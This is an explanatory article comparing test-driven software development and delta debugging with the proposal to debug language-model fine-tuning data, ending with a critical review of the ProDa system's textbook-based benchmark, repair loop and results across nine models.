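# Test-driven software engineering as a model for debugging AI training data

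## How test-driven development and fine-tuning work

In test-driven development, a programmer writes an automatic check for some new behaviour before writing the code that produces it. Engineers fine-tune a working language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Since 2026 some researchers have proposed debugging those examples much as programmers debug code, by testing the model, tracing its wrong answers to the examples behind them and repairing those examples. Programmers mostly take for granted that a failure will come back when they rebuild the same program, and that its cause is in some small place they can find. The proposal relies on both assumptions, which may or may not hold for training.

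### The software loop

A program begins as source code, text that people can read and edit. A compiler translates this text into instructions a machine can run, and programmers call the result a build. If the text breaks the grammar of the programming language, the compiler stops with an error. However, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) notes that successful compilation proves little beyond correct grammar, and the program may still do the wrong thing. To catch such mistakes, programmers write unit tests, small automatic checks that each run one piece of the program on a known input and compare the result with the expected answer.

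Kent Beck, the American programmer who popularised test-driven development around 1999, later found that people disagreed about what it was. Beck's *Canon TDD*, from December 2023, gives the procedure in five steps:

1. List the situations in which the new behaviour should work.
2. Turn exactly one item on the list into a test that runs.
3. Change the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass.
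4. If it seems worthwhile, tidy the code without changing what it does (programmers call this refactoring).
5. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

Many programmers know the middle steps as "red, green, refactor", after the colours testing tools use for failing and passing tests. Beck warns against two ways of cheating at step 3. One is to delete the comparison from the test, so that it only appears to pass. The other is to copy the program's output into the test as the expected answer, which makes the test worthless because nobody has worked out the right answer separately.

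Suppose a programmer needs a function (a named, reusable piece of code) that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The list has two items: for 0 the answer should be 0, and for 4 it should be 10. The programmer writes the test for 0, and then this code in the language Python:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total = total + i
    return total
```

The test for 0 passes. The programmer adds the test for 4, and it fails, because the function returns 6. In Python, `range(1, n)` stops just before *n*, so the loop adds only 1, 2 and 3. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. The programmer changes `range(1, n)` to `range(1, n + 1)` and reruns both tests, which pass.

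Programmers rerun the old test because a change can pass the new test and still break other behavior. A programmer in a hurry could have left the loop alone and changed the last line to `return total + 4`. The new test would pass, since 6 + 4 is 10, but `sum_to(0)` would return 4, an error that only the old test would expose. A regression test is an old test that programmers rerun after a change to see whether something that worked has broken. The breakage is called a regression.

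In everyday use, "bug" can mean either a fault, which is a defect in the code, or a failure, which is wrong behaviour visible from outside. In the example, the fault is the wrong end point of the loop, and the failure is the answer 6. The fault leads to the failure through a wrong internal state, in which the variable `total` holds 6 when it should hold 10. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, a work on the theory of debugging, calls this state an infection. Every failure can be traced back to an infection and every infection to a fault, but a fault does not always cause an infection, and an infection may disappear before anyone notices it. For example, `sum_to(0)` gives the right answer despite the fault, so passing every test does not prove that a program is free of faults.

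Debugging means tracing the chain backwards, a process that resembles a series of small experiments. In *Scientific Debugging*, the computer scientist Andreas Zeller works through a program that should sort the numbers 11 and 14 but includes a stray zero in the result. Zeller first guesses that the sorting routine is at fault. If so, the data should still be correct when the routine starts, with two numbers and a stated length of 2. When Zeller stops the program at that line, the list reads 11, 14, 0 and the length is 3. This rules out the guess, and the next hypothesis is that some earlier line called the routine with the wrong length. Two or three such checks narrow the search to a line or so. Each check requires that the failure recur when the program runs again and that a person can read the program's state.

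### How well test-driven development works

The most favourable evidence comes from industry. In 2008 Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues published a study of three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that had adopted test-driven development. According to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009), each team was compared with one that did not use the practice but worked on the same product, in the same programming languages and under the same higher-level manager. No team knew at the time that it would be part of a study. The study measured defect density, the number of defects found before release relative to the amount of code. In the figures that Kelly's *Study on benefits of TDD* reproduces, the test-driven teams had 0.61, 0.38, 0.24 and 0.09 times the defect density of their counterparts. Initial development took a subjectively estimated 15 to 35% longer. The reductions in defect density are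 large, but the teams were not assigned at random, and a team that takes up a demanding practice may have been more careful to begin with.

Controlled experiments are less favorable to test-driven development. In 2003 George and Williams split 24 professional engineers into two groups, and the test-driven group's code passed 18% more of the functional tests but took 16% longer to write, according to the summary in *TDFlow* (2025), a paper on AI coding systems. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) found no benefit across 12 experiments with 411 students and professionals, who wrote small programs such as a bowling scorekeeper. The comparison method used the same small, iterative steps, but participants wrote each test after the code. Test-first work scored about 7 percentage points lower on the researchers' own hidden tests, with a 95% confidence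 interval from 14.5 points lower to 0.3 higher, so there may be no real difference. Which program a participant had to write affected the results far more than the method did.

A fair objection to the result is that all the participants were new to test-driven development, and its benefits may take months to appear. Santos and colleagues offer another explanation for why the result conflicts with the industrial studies. Most case studies compare test-driven teams with "waterfall" teams, which write the whole program first and test it at the end. The waterfall teams therefore lack both the early tests and the short cycles. If the short cycles produce the benefit, a comparison between two short-cycle methods will show no difference.

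For *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016) recorded 39 professionals through a plug-in that logged every edit, compilation and test run. This produced 82 usable records, each of one person doing one task. A cycle ended whenever all the tests passed, and the median record had a typical cycle of about 4.4 minutes. Shorter cycles were associated with better code. In the fitted model, quality was about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale with cycles of 8 minutes than with cycles of about 50 minutes. More even cycle lengths were also associated with better code, though the evidence was weaker (p = .09). The share of cycles in which the test came first added so little to the model that it was dropped.

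This study was observational, so the result may reflect abler programmers working in shorter steps. Its model also explained only about 12% of the variation in quality. The two studies are not independent, since Fucci, Turhan, Oivo and Juristo worked on both. Still, their findings are consistent and suggest that quick, regular feedback from tests matters more than whether the tests or the code are written first.

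The wider literature will not settle the matter soon. *Reliability of Systematic Literature Reviews on Test-Driven Development* (Uyaguari, Acuña and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reviews covering 105 studies in total and found that only 3% of the studies appeared in all eight. It is also unclear how many "test-driven" programmers follow the procedure. *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?* (Ghafari, Gross and colleagues, 2020) cites a project that observed 2,443 developers over two and a half years and found strict test-driven patterns in 2.2% of the sessions in which anyone ran a test.

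Researchers have begun to try test-driven development with AI systems, which now write a good deal of code, and the gains vary with the model. *TDD-Agent* (2026) removed the prompt's instruction to write tests, and three models' scores on a coding benchmark fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), test-driven workflows made Sonnet considerably better at building web applications, but gave no consistent gain with Qwen3.5 when it had to interpret the test failures as well as write the code.

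*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) measures regressions. A small open model attempted 100 repairs to real Python projects, and the researchers counted how many previously passing tests its changes broke. Without extra guidance, the model broke 6.08% of them. With instructions to write tests first, it broke 9.94%, and with a list of the existing tests that each file could affect, it broke 1.82%. The 9.94% figure is somewhat suspect because three of the 100 repairs account for 603 of the 799 broken tests behind it. Without those three, the instructed model would have done better than the uninstructed one. The uninstructed total depends almost as heavily on a single repair, which accounts for 322 of its 562 broken tests.

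The TDAD tool reads the source code to find which functions call which and which files import which, then uses these connections to list the tests a change could affect. It can do this because the connections are written in the code.

### The fine-tuning loop

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The calculation uses adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Pretraining, a first and very large round of training, gives the weights their general values. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts those values using examples that each pair a prompt with the response the engineers want.

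For each example, the training program runs the model on the prompt and looks up, at every position in the desired response, the probability the model gave to the token that actually stands there. From these probabilities it computes the loss, a single number for how badly the model predicted the response:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

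Here *θ* is all the model's weights, *x* is the prompt, and *y*₁ to *y*_T are the *T* tokens of the response. A token the model gave probability 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum, one given probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given probability 1 adds 0.

The program then computes the gradient, which tells it for every weight how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. It moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

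$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

The factor *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice the program averages the loss over a batch of examples before each step and uses a somewhat more elaborate update rule. It goes through the whole set of examples, often two or three times. Many teams save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. A block of 16.8 million weights may need only 65,536 new ones.

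All the examples change the same weights, so an update that improves one response also shifts the probabilities of many others. No part of the model belongs to example 512 in the way that line 3 of `sum_to` belongs to the loop.

The order of the examples affects the trained model too. Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, which starts at 0, and is trained on two examples. Example A has the loss ½(*w* − 1)², which is lowest at *w* = 1, and example B has the loss ½(*w* − 3)², which is lowest at *w* = 3. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves the weight halfway towards the lowest point for the current example. Training on A and then B takes the weight from 0 to 0.5 to 1.75, while training on B and then A takes it from 0 to 1.5 to 1.25.

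Training programs shuffle their examples into an order determined by the seed, a number from which the computer generates all the "random" choices of a run. The seed also determines the starting values of any new weights. Changing the seed puts the same examples in a different order.

Once training ends, engineers score the model on a benchmark, a set of questions with an answer key or some other rule for grading. A program gives the model each question, grades the replies and reports the share that were correct. The questions should be held out, meaning that they weren't used to choose or write the training data, since a model can do well on questions it has already seen without learning anything more general. O'Reilly's *Test-Driven Machine Learning*, an early attempt to apply unit tests to systems that learn, describes a test in which the model trains on one half of the data and passes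 if it gets fewer than 5% of the other half wrong. Pass marks like this are normal in machine learning, though a programmer would not accept a `sum_to` that failed on 4% of its inputs.

The most obvious difference between the two loops is how long they take. The programmer James Shore, in *AoAD2 Practice*, advises steps small enough to give feedback within a minute or two, and rebuilding a modest program and running its unit tests takes seconds or minutes. Fine-tuning a model commonly takes hours, and training a large one from the start takes months. Fucci and colleagues recorded a 4.4-minute cycle for programmers, which allows about 110 cycles in an eight-hour day. An engineer whose training run takes four hours completes two. Short cycles were the part of test-driven development that Fucci and colleagues' study most clearly tied to better code.

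## The argument from software debugging to data debugging

An engineer who can train a model only twice a day cannot find bad examples by trial and error. Programmers have methods for finding one bad line among many thousands without testing each one, and data debugging is appealing largely because people hope these methods will also work on training examples. That hope rests on an analogy between training and compilation, which is useful only if training shares the features of compilation that make debugging work.

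### From source code to training data

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the analogy its best-known form in *Software 2.0* (2017). In ordinary software, a compiler turns source code into a binary, or build. For a neural network, Karpathy argues, the source code is the dataset together with the network's architecture (the layout of its calculations), and training compiles the dataset into the binary, which is the finished network. Because most teams use standard architectures and training programs, most of the "programming" is collecting, cleaning and labelling data. Karpathy expected new tools for this work, such as an editor that picks out images with a high loss, since their labels may be wrong. Another example was a version of the code-sharing site GitHub in which each saved change adds examples or edits labels.

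In this version of the analogy the dataset has two jobs. It defines the behaviour that the engineers want, and it is also the source code that should produce that behaviour. That leaves nothing separate to check the data against. Programmers normally have a specification, a statement of what the program should do, and they write both the code and the tests to match it. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming with Data*, complete the analogy by adding a specification and tests:

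| Software | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Specification | Description of what the model should know or do |
| Source code | Training examples |
| Compiler | Training program |
| Binary | Fine-tuned model |
| Unit tests | Benchmark items |
| Bug fix | Data patch (examples added, removed or rewritten to repair a particular failure) |

### Five premises and what they predict

A programmer can usually use a failing test to make a lasting repair because five conditions hold, at least roughly. The argument for data debugging assumes that they also hold for training. Each assumption leads to a prediction that an experiment could refute.

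In software, the code and the tests are based on the same specification. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a tax program with separate parts for income, deductions and the printed return. If the return is wrong, a programmer can check each part against the tax rules to find the mistake. The prediction for AI training is that if engineers write the training examples and the benchmark from the same description of a subject, a failed benchmark item will point to missing or wrong examples. Adding or correcting those examples should fix the item more often than adding the same number of examples chosen without looking at the failure.

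This premise is shaky for many tasks. Kästner and colleagues observe that people use machine learning precisely where nobody can write the specification. Their example is captioning photographs, where human judges disagree about which captions are good. They add that most software specifications are also informal or unwritten, but programmers manage because they can work out what a component should do when the question comes up. The premise is probably safest for textbook facts and weakest for matters such as tone.

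Rebuilding a program from the same source code normally reproduces its bugs. If training is repeatable in this way, two models trained on the same data with different seeds should fail the same benchmark items. An engineer could keep the seed fixed, but removing one example can still move many others into different batches, so the new run differs from the old one for reasons unrelated to that example's content.

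The programmer also expects the cause to be in a small part of the code. The corresponding prediction about training data is called locality. For a typical failed item, removing or correcting some small set of training examples and then retraining should make the model answer correctly. Changing the same number of randomly chosen examples should not.

Once programmers have found a fault, they can usually repair it without disturbing the rest of the program, and they rerun the old tests to make sure. A model trained on repaired data should likewise keep its earlier right answers. Some answers may change between any two training runs, so the baseline is retraining on the unrepaired data with a new random seed. Repairing the data should cause no more pass-to-fail changes (items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) than this baseline does.

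The last premise, that a program that passes its tests is right, is not strictly true even in software. `sum_to` passed the test for 0 with the fault still in it. Zeller points out in *When Abstraction Fails* that a program can even meet its specification perfectly and still be wrong, because the specification is wrong. Programmers rely on a weaker assumption, that a program that passes good tests will probably also work on untested inputs. For training, the corresponding prediction is that when engineers repair the data in response to failed items, scores on held-out items about the same subject will rise about as much as scores on the failed items. If only the failed items improve, the repairs have taught the model to answer those items but not the subject more generally.

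A failure could satisfy some of these premises and not others. For example, it might recur every time but depend on the whole dataset. Finding the cause mainly requires repeatability and locality, and a standard search method in software debugging shows exactly how much of each is needed.

### Delta debugging

Delta debugging is an automatic search for the part of a change, or of an input, that makes a program fail. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes an early case. A new version of GDB, a debugging program, had stopped working with DDD, the graphical front end that Zeller had written for it. The two versions of GDB differed in 178,000 lines. Zeller's search program grouped these into 8,721 changes, applied subsets of them to the old version and checked each time whether the failure appeared. The search took 470 tests and 48 hours, whereas testing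 the changes one at a time would have taken 37 days. It traced the failure to a single line, where GDB's programmers had changed "arguments" to "argument list" in a message that DDD could then no longer interpret.

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, apply the idea to inputs. Their basic algorithm, ddmin, starts with a set of elements that makes the program fail, such as the lines of a web page, and shrinks it:

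1. Split the set into two parts and test each part alone. If one still causes the failure, throw the other away and start again with the part that fails.
2. If neither does, remove each part in turn and test what is left. If the remainder still causes the failure, keep only the remainder and carry on.
3. If nothing has failed, split the set into twice as many smaller parts and try again.
4. Stop when the parts are single elements and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

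Suppose there are eight elements and number 7 causes the failure by itself. The search takes five tests:

| Test | Elements kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | passes |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | fails |
| 3 | 5, 6 | passes |
| 4 | 7, 8 | fails |
| 5 | 7 | fails |

The search is slower if the failure needs elements 1, 7 and 8 together. Neither half contains all three, so neither half fails, and no quarter fails either. However, the set still fails after the algorithm removes 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, and then 2. The last three tests show that removing any one of 1, 7 or 8 stops the failure. The whole search takes 19 different tests.

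In Zeller and Hildebrandt's best-known example, the Mozilla web browser crashed when it printed a certain page. In 57 tests, the ddmin algorithm cut the page from 896 lines to one, and a further run cut that line to the single tag `<SELECT>`.

A second algorithm, dd, shrinks the failing set and enlarges a passing set until the two differ as little as possible. The C compiler GCC crashed on a program of 755 characters, which ddmin reduced to 77 characters in 731 tests. In 59 tests, dd found two characters that made the difference between a crash and a successful compilation. If every test gives a clear pass or fail, dd needs at most about log₂ *n* tests for *n* elements and always narrows the difference to a single element. In the worst case, both algorithms need *n*² + 3*n* tests.

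Zeller's 1999 paper names three conditions under which the search is sure to find a minimal cause:

- Consistency: every subset of the changes gives a clear pass or fail.
- Monotony: if a set of changes causes the failure, no larger set that contains it passes.
- Unambiguity: the failure has one cause, and no separate set of changes would produce it independently.

Real programs often break these conditions, but the search still works fairly well. Most of the first 457 tests in the GDB case gave no clear result, which slowed the search but did not stop it. If a failure has two independent causes, the search finds one of them, and the programmer can undo that change and run the search again.

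A lack of monotony can be more misleading. Zeller and Hildebrandt imagine a program that fails whenever an opening tag in a web page has no closing tag. On the input `<A></A><B>`, it fails because of `<B>`. The search may still reduce the input to `<A>`, which was harmless in the original because `</A>` followed it.

All three conditions assume that the test gives the same result every time it is run on the same subset, because the definitions treat the test as a mathematical function. In the 2002 study, random input caused 42 crashes in Unix programs. Two of them did not recur reliably, and there is no ddmin result for either.

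### Halving the training data

Pan and colleagues released a set of 160,000 training examples. Suppose that the original model answered a question correctly, the model fine-tuned on this set gets it wrong, and one example is to blame. The engineer trains the original model on half of the examples and asks the question again. If the answer is wrong, the bad example is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other. The engineer then splits the half with the bad example and repeats the test. Since log₂ 160,000 is about 17.3, 18 retrainings are enough to find the example. At four hours each, they would take three days, while removing the examples one at a time and retraining after each removal could take 73 years.

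Data is easier to search than code in one respect, because training code will run on almost any subset of examples, while applying only half of a set of changes to a program often leaves it unable to build. But a completed training run does not necessarily give a clear result.

If chance effects in training make each verdict wrong one time in ten, the probability that all 18 verdicts are right is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. The search never returns to a half that it has discarded, so a single wrong verdict makes it end at the wrong example, and the result would not reveal the mistake. The engineer could train five models on every subset, with different seeds, and go by the majority. If the errors are independent, this raises the chance of success to about 86%, but it takes 90 retrainings, or 15 days. A failure that appears in only half of all training runs is much harder to trace, because "this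 subset causes the failure" then has no definite meaning. The engineer would have to compare failure rates, which requires many runs per subset.

The other danger is that no single example causes the failure. Imagine that 3,000 of the examples are slightly misleading, and that the model gets the question wrong whenever at least 1,000 of them are in the training set. Every test clearly passes or fails, and adding examples never fixes a failure. The search ends with a set of 1,000 examples, and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear. But splitting the data differently would have produced a different 1,000. Deleting those 1,000 would not fix the model, because 2,000 misleading examples would remain. The last step alone, checking that each of the 1,000 is necessary, takes 1,000 retrainings, or more than five months.

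Repeated mistakes cause a milder version of this problem. If 40 examples contain the same wrong fact and any one of them is enough to mislead the model, removing the one copy the search finds won't fix the failure. Finding all 40 this way would take about 720 retrainings, though an engineer who had read the first copy could probably find the rest with a text search.

Monotony is also doubtful for training. Correct examples can outweigh a wrong one, much as `</A>` made `<A>` harmless. A model trained on a few hundred examples might therefore fail because of an error that has no effect in the full set of 160,000, and the search would then identify an example unrelated to the original failure as its cause.

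### Wrong examples and missing examples

All of this assumes that the fault is something in the data that shouldn't be there. Software has faults of that sort, and Zeller's 1999 paper includes one from DDD itself. Version 3.1.2 crashed when given the name of a nonexistent file, while version 3.1.1 had shown an error message. The search went through 344 changes in 31 tests, or in 12 when it used the dates of the changes, and found one altered line. That line used a pointer (a variable that holds a location in memory) before the program had given it a value, so a programmer could fix the fault by correcting the line.

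In a fault of omission, something is missing from the program, but no existing line is wrong. When Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random characters to FLEX, a tool that generates text-processing programs, it crashed on any stretch of 2,121 or more characters without a line break or a null character. They attribute this to a buffer overrun, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there, usually because nobody wrote a check on the length. In one run, delta debugging reduced the input to 2,122 characters in 494 tests, then needed more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. Removing any of the remaining 2,121 characters prevented the crash, but none of them was a mistake, and the repair is to add a length check to the program.

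Training data can have both defects, wrong examples and missing ones. An image of a cat labelled "dog" is a wrong example, and Karpathy's imagined editor would search for such images. But when a network fails on rare cases, Karpathy would add more labelled examples of those cases, which treats the failure as an omission. Pan and colleagues trace gaps in a model's knowledge to "missing or malformed" entries.

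The difference matters because a search that only removes examples cannot find a missing one. Methods that rank the lines of a program by how often failing tests run them have the same limitation. Delta debugging needs a version that passes as well as one that fails, and in fine-tuning the natural passing version is the original model. If the original model also got the question wrong, an omission may be involved, and removing examples leads back to a model that fails. This is probably common when engineers fine-tune a model to teach it a new subject, since they chose the subject because the model did not know it.

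Delta debugging can look for something missing if somebody supplies a list of candidates. Zeller and Hildebrandt found that the GCC crash went away when they switched on all 31 of the compiler's optimisation settings, and in seven tests the search identified one setting that prevented the crash by itself. An engineer could do the same with a list of possible new training examples, by adding all of them and then narrowing down which ones cure the failure. Writing the list is difficult because something outside the data has to suggest what ought to be there, whereas an engineer can search the data for a wrong example without knowing what the mistake is. The premise about a shared specification therefore matters most for faults of omission.

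### The entanglement objection

Several researchers argued early on that learned systems do not divide into separate parts in the way debugging requires. Mineiro (2017), in *Software Engineering vs Machine Learning Concepts*, observes that programmers break a problem into smaller ones, solve each and combine the solutions, whereas machine learning solves problems only approximately.

The most quoted version of the objection is the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. If a model uses a hundred input signals and the values of one begin to change, retraining may alter the weight it gives to the other 99. They also apply the principle to settings and to the selection of training data. They note that compilers and similar tools can list dependencies between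 pieces of code, but that comparable tools for data are much less common. The principle counts against locality, and even more against the premise that a repair can leave everything else unchanged.

Engineers at Microsoft reported similar trouble. For *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) interviewed 14 of them and collected survey answers from 551. One difference they identify from ordinary software is that models in the same product affect one another even when separate teams build them and keep the code apart. Improving one model can make the whole product worse, because the others are tuned to its old mistakes. This evidence comes from experience rather than measurement, and it bears only indirectly on examples in one training set because it concerns several models in one product.

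*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from a system that captioned photographs in three stages. One model listed the objects in the picture, another wrote 500 possible sentences from the list, and a third chose the best sentence. For a picture of a toy bear with glasses and a keyboard, the list wrongly included "computer", and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". When the researchers corrected the list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, because the sentence-writing model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and added a person instead. Correcting one part made the caption worse, which should not happen in the tax program.

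Kästner and colleagues reply that ordinary software has entangled faults too, and programmers still debug it. They describe two plug-ins for the blogging program WordPress, one that replaces the tag `[:weather:]` and one that turns the characters `:]` into a smiley. Each works by itself, but with both installed, the smiley plug-in may run first and break the weather tag by turning its end into a smiley. Neither plug-in has an obvious fault, and nobody could check every combination of plug-ins in advance. Programmers build from separate parts anyway, test them together, and fix conflicts as they find them, in this case by always running the smiley plug-in last. Kästner and colleagues think this works most of the time.

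Good evidence supports the reply. Delta debugging can find causes that are combinations of changes. In one of Zeller's examples with eight changes, the program fails only when changes 3 and 6 are both present, and the search identifies the pair in seven tests. Nushi and colleagues also debugged their entangled captioning system. They paid people to correct the output of each stage by hand, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version and had others judge the captions. Correcting the three stages improved the system by 18%, 3% and 27% respectively. The designers had expected the object list to matter most, but the final choice of sentence did. The experiment worked because the researchers could correct one stage while holding the others fixed.

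That is harder to do inside a single model. WordPress plug-ins can run in a fixed order, and Android phones keep each app's files separate, but training examples all change the same weights. The reply therefore shows that debugging is possible despite entanglement, but not that it will be practical for training data. The CACE principle doesn't settle whether it will be practical either, because although adding an example can change every weight in a model, small changes to the weights may leave nearly all of the answers as they were. If a data patch alters three answers in a thousand, an engineer can check those three and carry on much as a programmer would, but if it alters a hundred, each repair is likely to create more work than it saves.

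## ProDa, a test-driven loop for fine-tuning data

In April 2026 Pan and colleagues built ProDa, a working system based on the analogy, and tried it on textbook material from 16 academic disciplines. ProDa generates a benchmark and a set of training examples from the same description of a subject. It then trains a model, diagnoses the wrong answers and generates new examples to repair them. All nine models in the experiment had a higher average score after the repair, but it is much less clear that they improved because ProDa traced their failures to the training data.

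### The case for a shared specification

Pan and colleagues first describe how teams usually fine-tune a model for a specialised field. A team collects documents, generates questions and answers from them, trains the model and scores it on a benchmark made by others for another purpose. When the model gets a question wrong, the team can't link the question to any part of the training data, so it adds more data of every kind without knowing whether that will help. Pan and colleagues call this an open loop, meaning that the results never feed back into the data. They accept that an open loop works for pretraining, where trillions of tokens cover most subjects. But good textbooks on a specialised field are scarce, and the usual process wastes the information in each wrong answer.

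Their remedy is a shared specification, which in ProDa is a structured summary of the textbooks. Every training example and benchmark item is labeled with the parts of the summary it came from. Engineers should therefore be able to trace a failed item to particular facts, and then to the examples that should have taught them. If this works, they could repair a model's knowledge about as deliberately as they repair a program, without understanding the model's weights. Pan and colleagues also present their results as an answer to the objection that training data is too entangled to debug, writing that with a shared specification "this entanglement is not irreducible".

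### From textbooks to tests and training examples

The raw material was 117,000 textbook-level documents. Language models classified the documents and scored passages on qualities such as depth of reasoning, and the researchers kept 48,000 passages with about 1.5 billion tokens. From these, another language model extracted knowledge at three levels:

- A reasoning chain is a sequence of steps, about nine on average, in which each step leads to the next. Each passage yields one chain.
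- A relation is a statement that links two neighbouring steps of a chain.
- A concept is a term that appears in a relation, stored with a short definition.

The result was 43,953 chains, 186,784 relations and 227,869 concepts.

One of the paper's examples comes from optics. Light that passes through a narrow slit spreads into a pattern of bright and dark bands, and a method named after the physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel explains why. An illustrative chain for it might run like this:

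1. For a given direction, divide the slit into strips so that light from neighbouring strips arrives half a wavelength out of step.
2. Light from each pair of neighbouring strips cancels out.
3. If the number of strips is odd, one strip has no partner and its light produces a bright band.
4. Directions further from the centre have more strips, so the strip left over is a smaller share of the slit.
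5. The outer bright bands are therefore dimmer.

The link between steps 4 and 5 is a relation, and "uncancelled zone", the name for the strip left over, is a concept.

ProDa builds the benchmark, ProDa-16, from the chains before training starts. Each item is a multiple-choice question about one chain. Most items have several correct options, and the model has to choose all of them and no others. To make wrong options, ProDa swaps a concept for a related one, reverses a relation (so that "promotes" becomes "inhibits") or cuts the chain short so that its conclusion is incomplete.

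The training examples come from the relations and concepts instead. A model can therefore learn each link of a chain in training, but it has to join the links itself in the test, so it cannot pass simply by reciting a training example. The first round had 160,000 training examples, 10,000 for each discipline. Of these, 60% were open-ended questions, 23% were questions with one correct option, 10% were true-or-false questions and 7% were questions with several correct options.

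ProDa-16 also ranks models in much the same order as established benchmarks. Its average rank correlation with 11 of them was 0.847, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence that ProDa-16 measures real ability in models that have not trained on material written around its questions.

### One failure from diagnosis to repair

After the first round, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, answered 9,268 of the 14,072 benchmark items (65.86%) correctly. One of the 4,804 items it got wrong was a question about Fresnel's method. The correct options were A, B and D, but the model chose all four, including C, which gave a wrong geometric reason for the loss of brightness.

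ProDa uses a language model to sort each failed item into one of two categories. In a concept gap, the fine-tuned model lacks a piece of knowledge or confuses it with another. In a reasoning deficit, the fine-tuned model has the pieces but fails to combine them. The diagnosing model classified the Fresnel failure as a concept gap. The diagnostic report that Pan and colleagues print lists the concept as "Interference in diffraction patterns" and recommends reviewing the principles of diffraction and interference. Their case study, which appears to describe the same item, locates the fault more precisely, in the concept of the uncancelled zone and the relation between that zone's share of the slit and the brightness of the band.

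A language model then writes 20 repair examples for each failure. Twelve are open-ended, six have several correct options and two are true-or-false. For a concept gap, the prompt includes the concept's definition, related facts and the failed item with the wrong answer. At least two of the examples must explicitly correct the mistake. In the Fresnel case, the repair examples compared the light energy from different zones.

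ProDa repairs a reasoning deficit with training examples that work through an argument. Pan and colleagues describe a question about a World Trade Organization ruling on Japan's tests of fruit varieties. The model mistook an alternative that the United States had proposed for the panel's own finding, so the repair examples worked through the three-part legal test the panel had applied.

The second training set again has 160,000 examples. Each discipline's share of the set matches its share of the errors, so a discipline with 10% of the errors gets 16,000 examples. Repair examples fill part of each share, and examples from the first round fill the rest. Reusing earlier examples, a technique called replay, is meant to keep the model from losing what it has already learned. The replayed examples must concern different relations from the repairs. After training on this set, the model no longer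 chose option C.

### Scores before and after the repair

Pan and colleagues ran one cycle of repair on nine models. They also tested each model on parts of two established benchmarks, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, to see whether fine-tuning had damaged its general knowledge. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and its last two columns compare the original model with the repaired one.

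| Model | ProDa-16, round one | ProDa-16, round two | Gain in points | MMLU, original → repaired | C-Eval, original → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.35 | 63.02 | 32.67 | 66.20 → 66.21 | 60.64 → 50.23 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.42 | 67.87 | 17.45 | 70.16 → 69.11 | 75.45 → 76.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.86 | 70.79 | 4.93 | 76.17 → 76.44 | 83.18 → 83.38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.12 | 76.30 | 6.18 | 80.18 → 80.34 | 86.69 → 86.70 |
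| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.54 | 78.84 | 2.30 | 82.50 → 83.18 | 92.21 → 92.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.79 | 67.46 | 1.67 | 72.27 → 72.85 | 74.84 → 75.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.25 | 75.97 | 3.72 | 76.12 → 77.49 | 80.35 → 80.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.44 | 77.21 | 0.77 | 78.86 → 79.39 | 84.97 → 85.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.35 | 79.52 | 2.17 | 82.29 → 82.39 | 87.66 → 87.93 |

The median gain is 3.72 points. Llama gained the most, but most of its gain was not in knowledge. Pan and colleagues attribute its first-round score of 30.35% to an inability to follow the answer format. Meta's chat version of the same model scored 60.65% without any ProDa data, only about two points below the repaired model.

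The averages also don't show that scores fell in 14 of the 144 combinations of model and discipline. The largest drops were in astronomy, where Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B each lost seven points. ProDa-16 has only 200 astronomy questions, so seven points is 14 questions. Chance might explain a drop that size in one model, but all four Qwen3 models scored lower in astronomy.

Pan and colleagues do not discuss the cause, but it may lie in their rule for dividing up the training set. Models make few errors in a discipline with few test items, so it gets few examples in the second round. Under the rule, astronomy's share for these two models would have dropped from 10,000 examples to about 2,600, or from six examples per relation to fewer than two. This can't be the whole explanation, because psychology and sociology also have few test items and no model lost points in either.

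Eight of the nine repaired models matched or beat the original on MMLU, and eight did so on the Chinese-language C-Eval. The exception on C-Eval was Llama, which fell from 60.64% to 49.54% in the first round and recovered only to 50.23% in the second. Pan and colleagues describe general capabilities as "fully preserved", which is not true of Llama's performance in Chinese.

The ProDa paper also points out that after one round of debugging, the 32-billion-weight model Qwen3-32B beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 76.82%. But Qwen3-32B had already scored 77.35% before any debugging, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of the repair.

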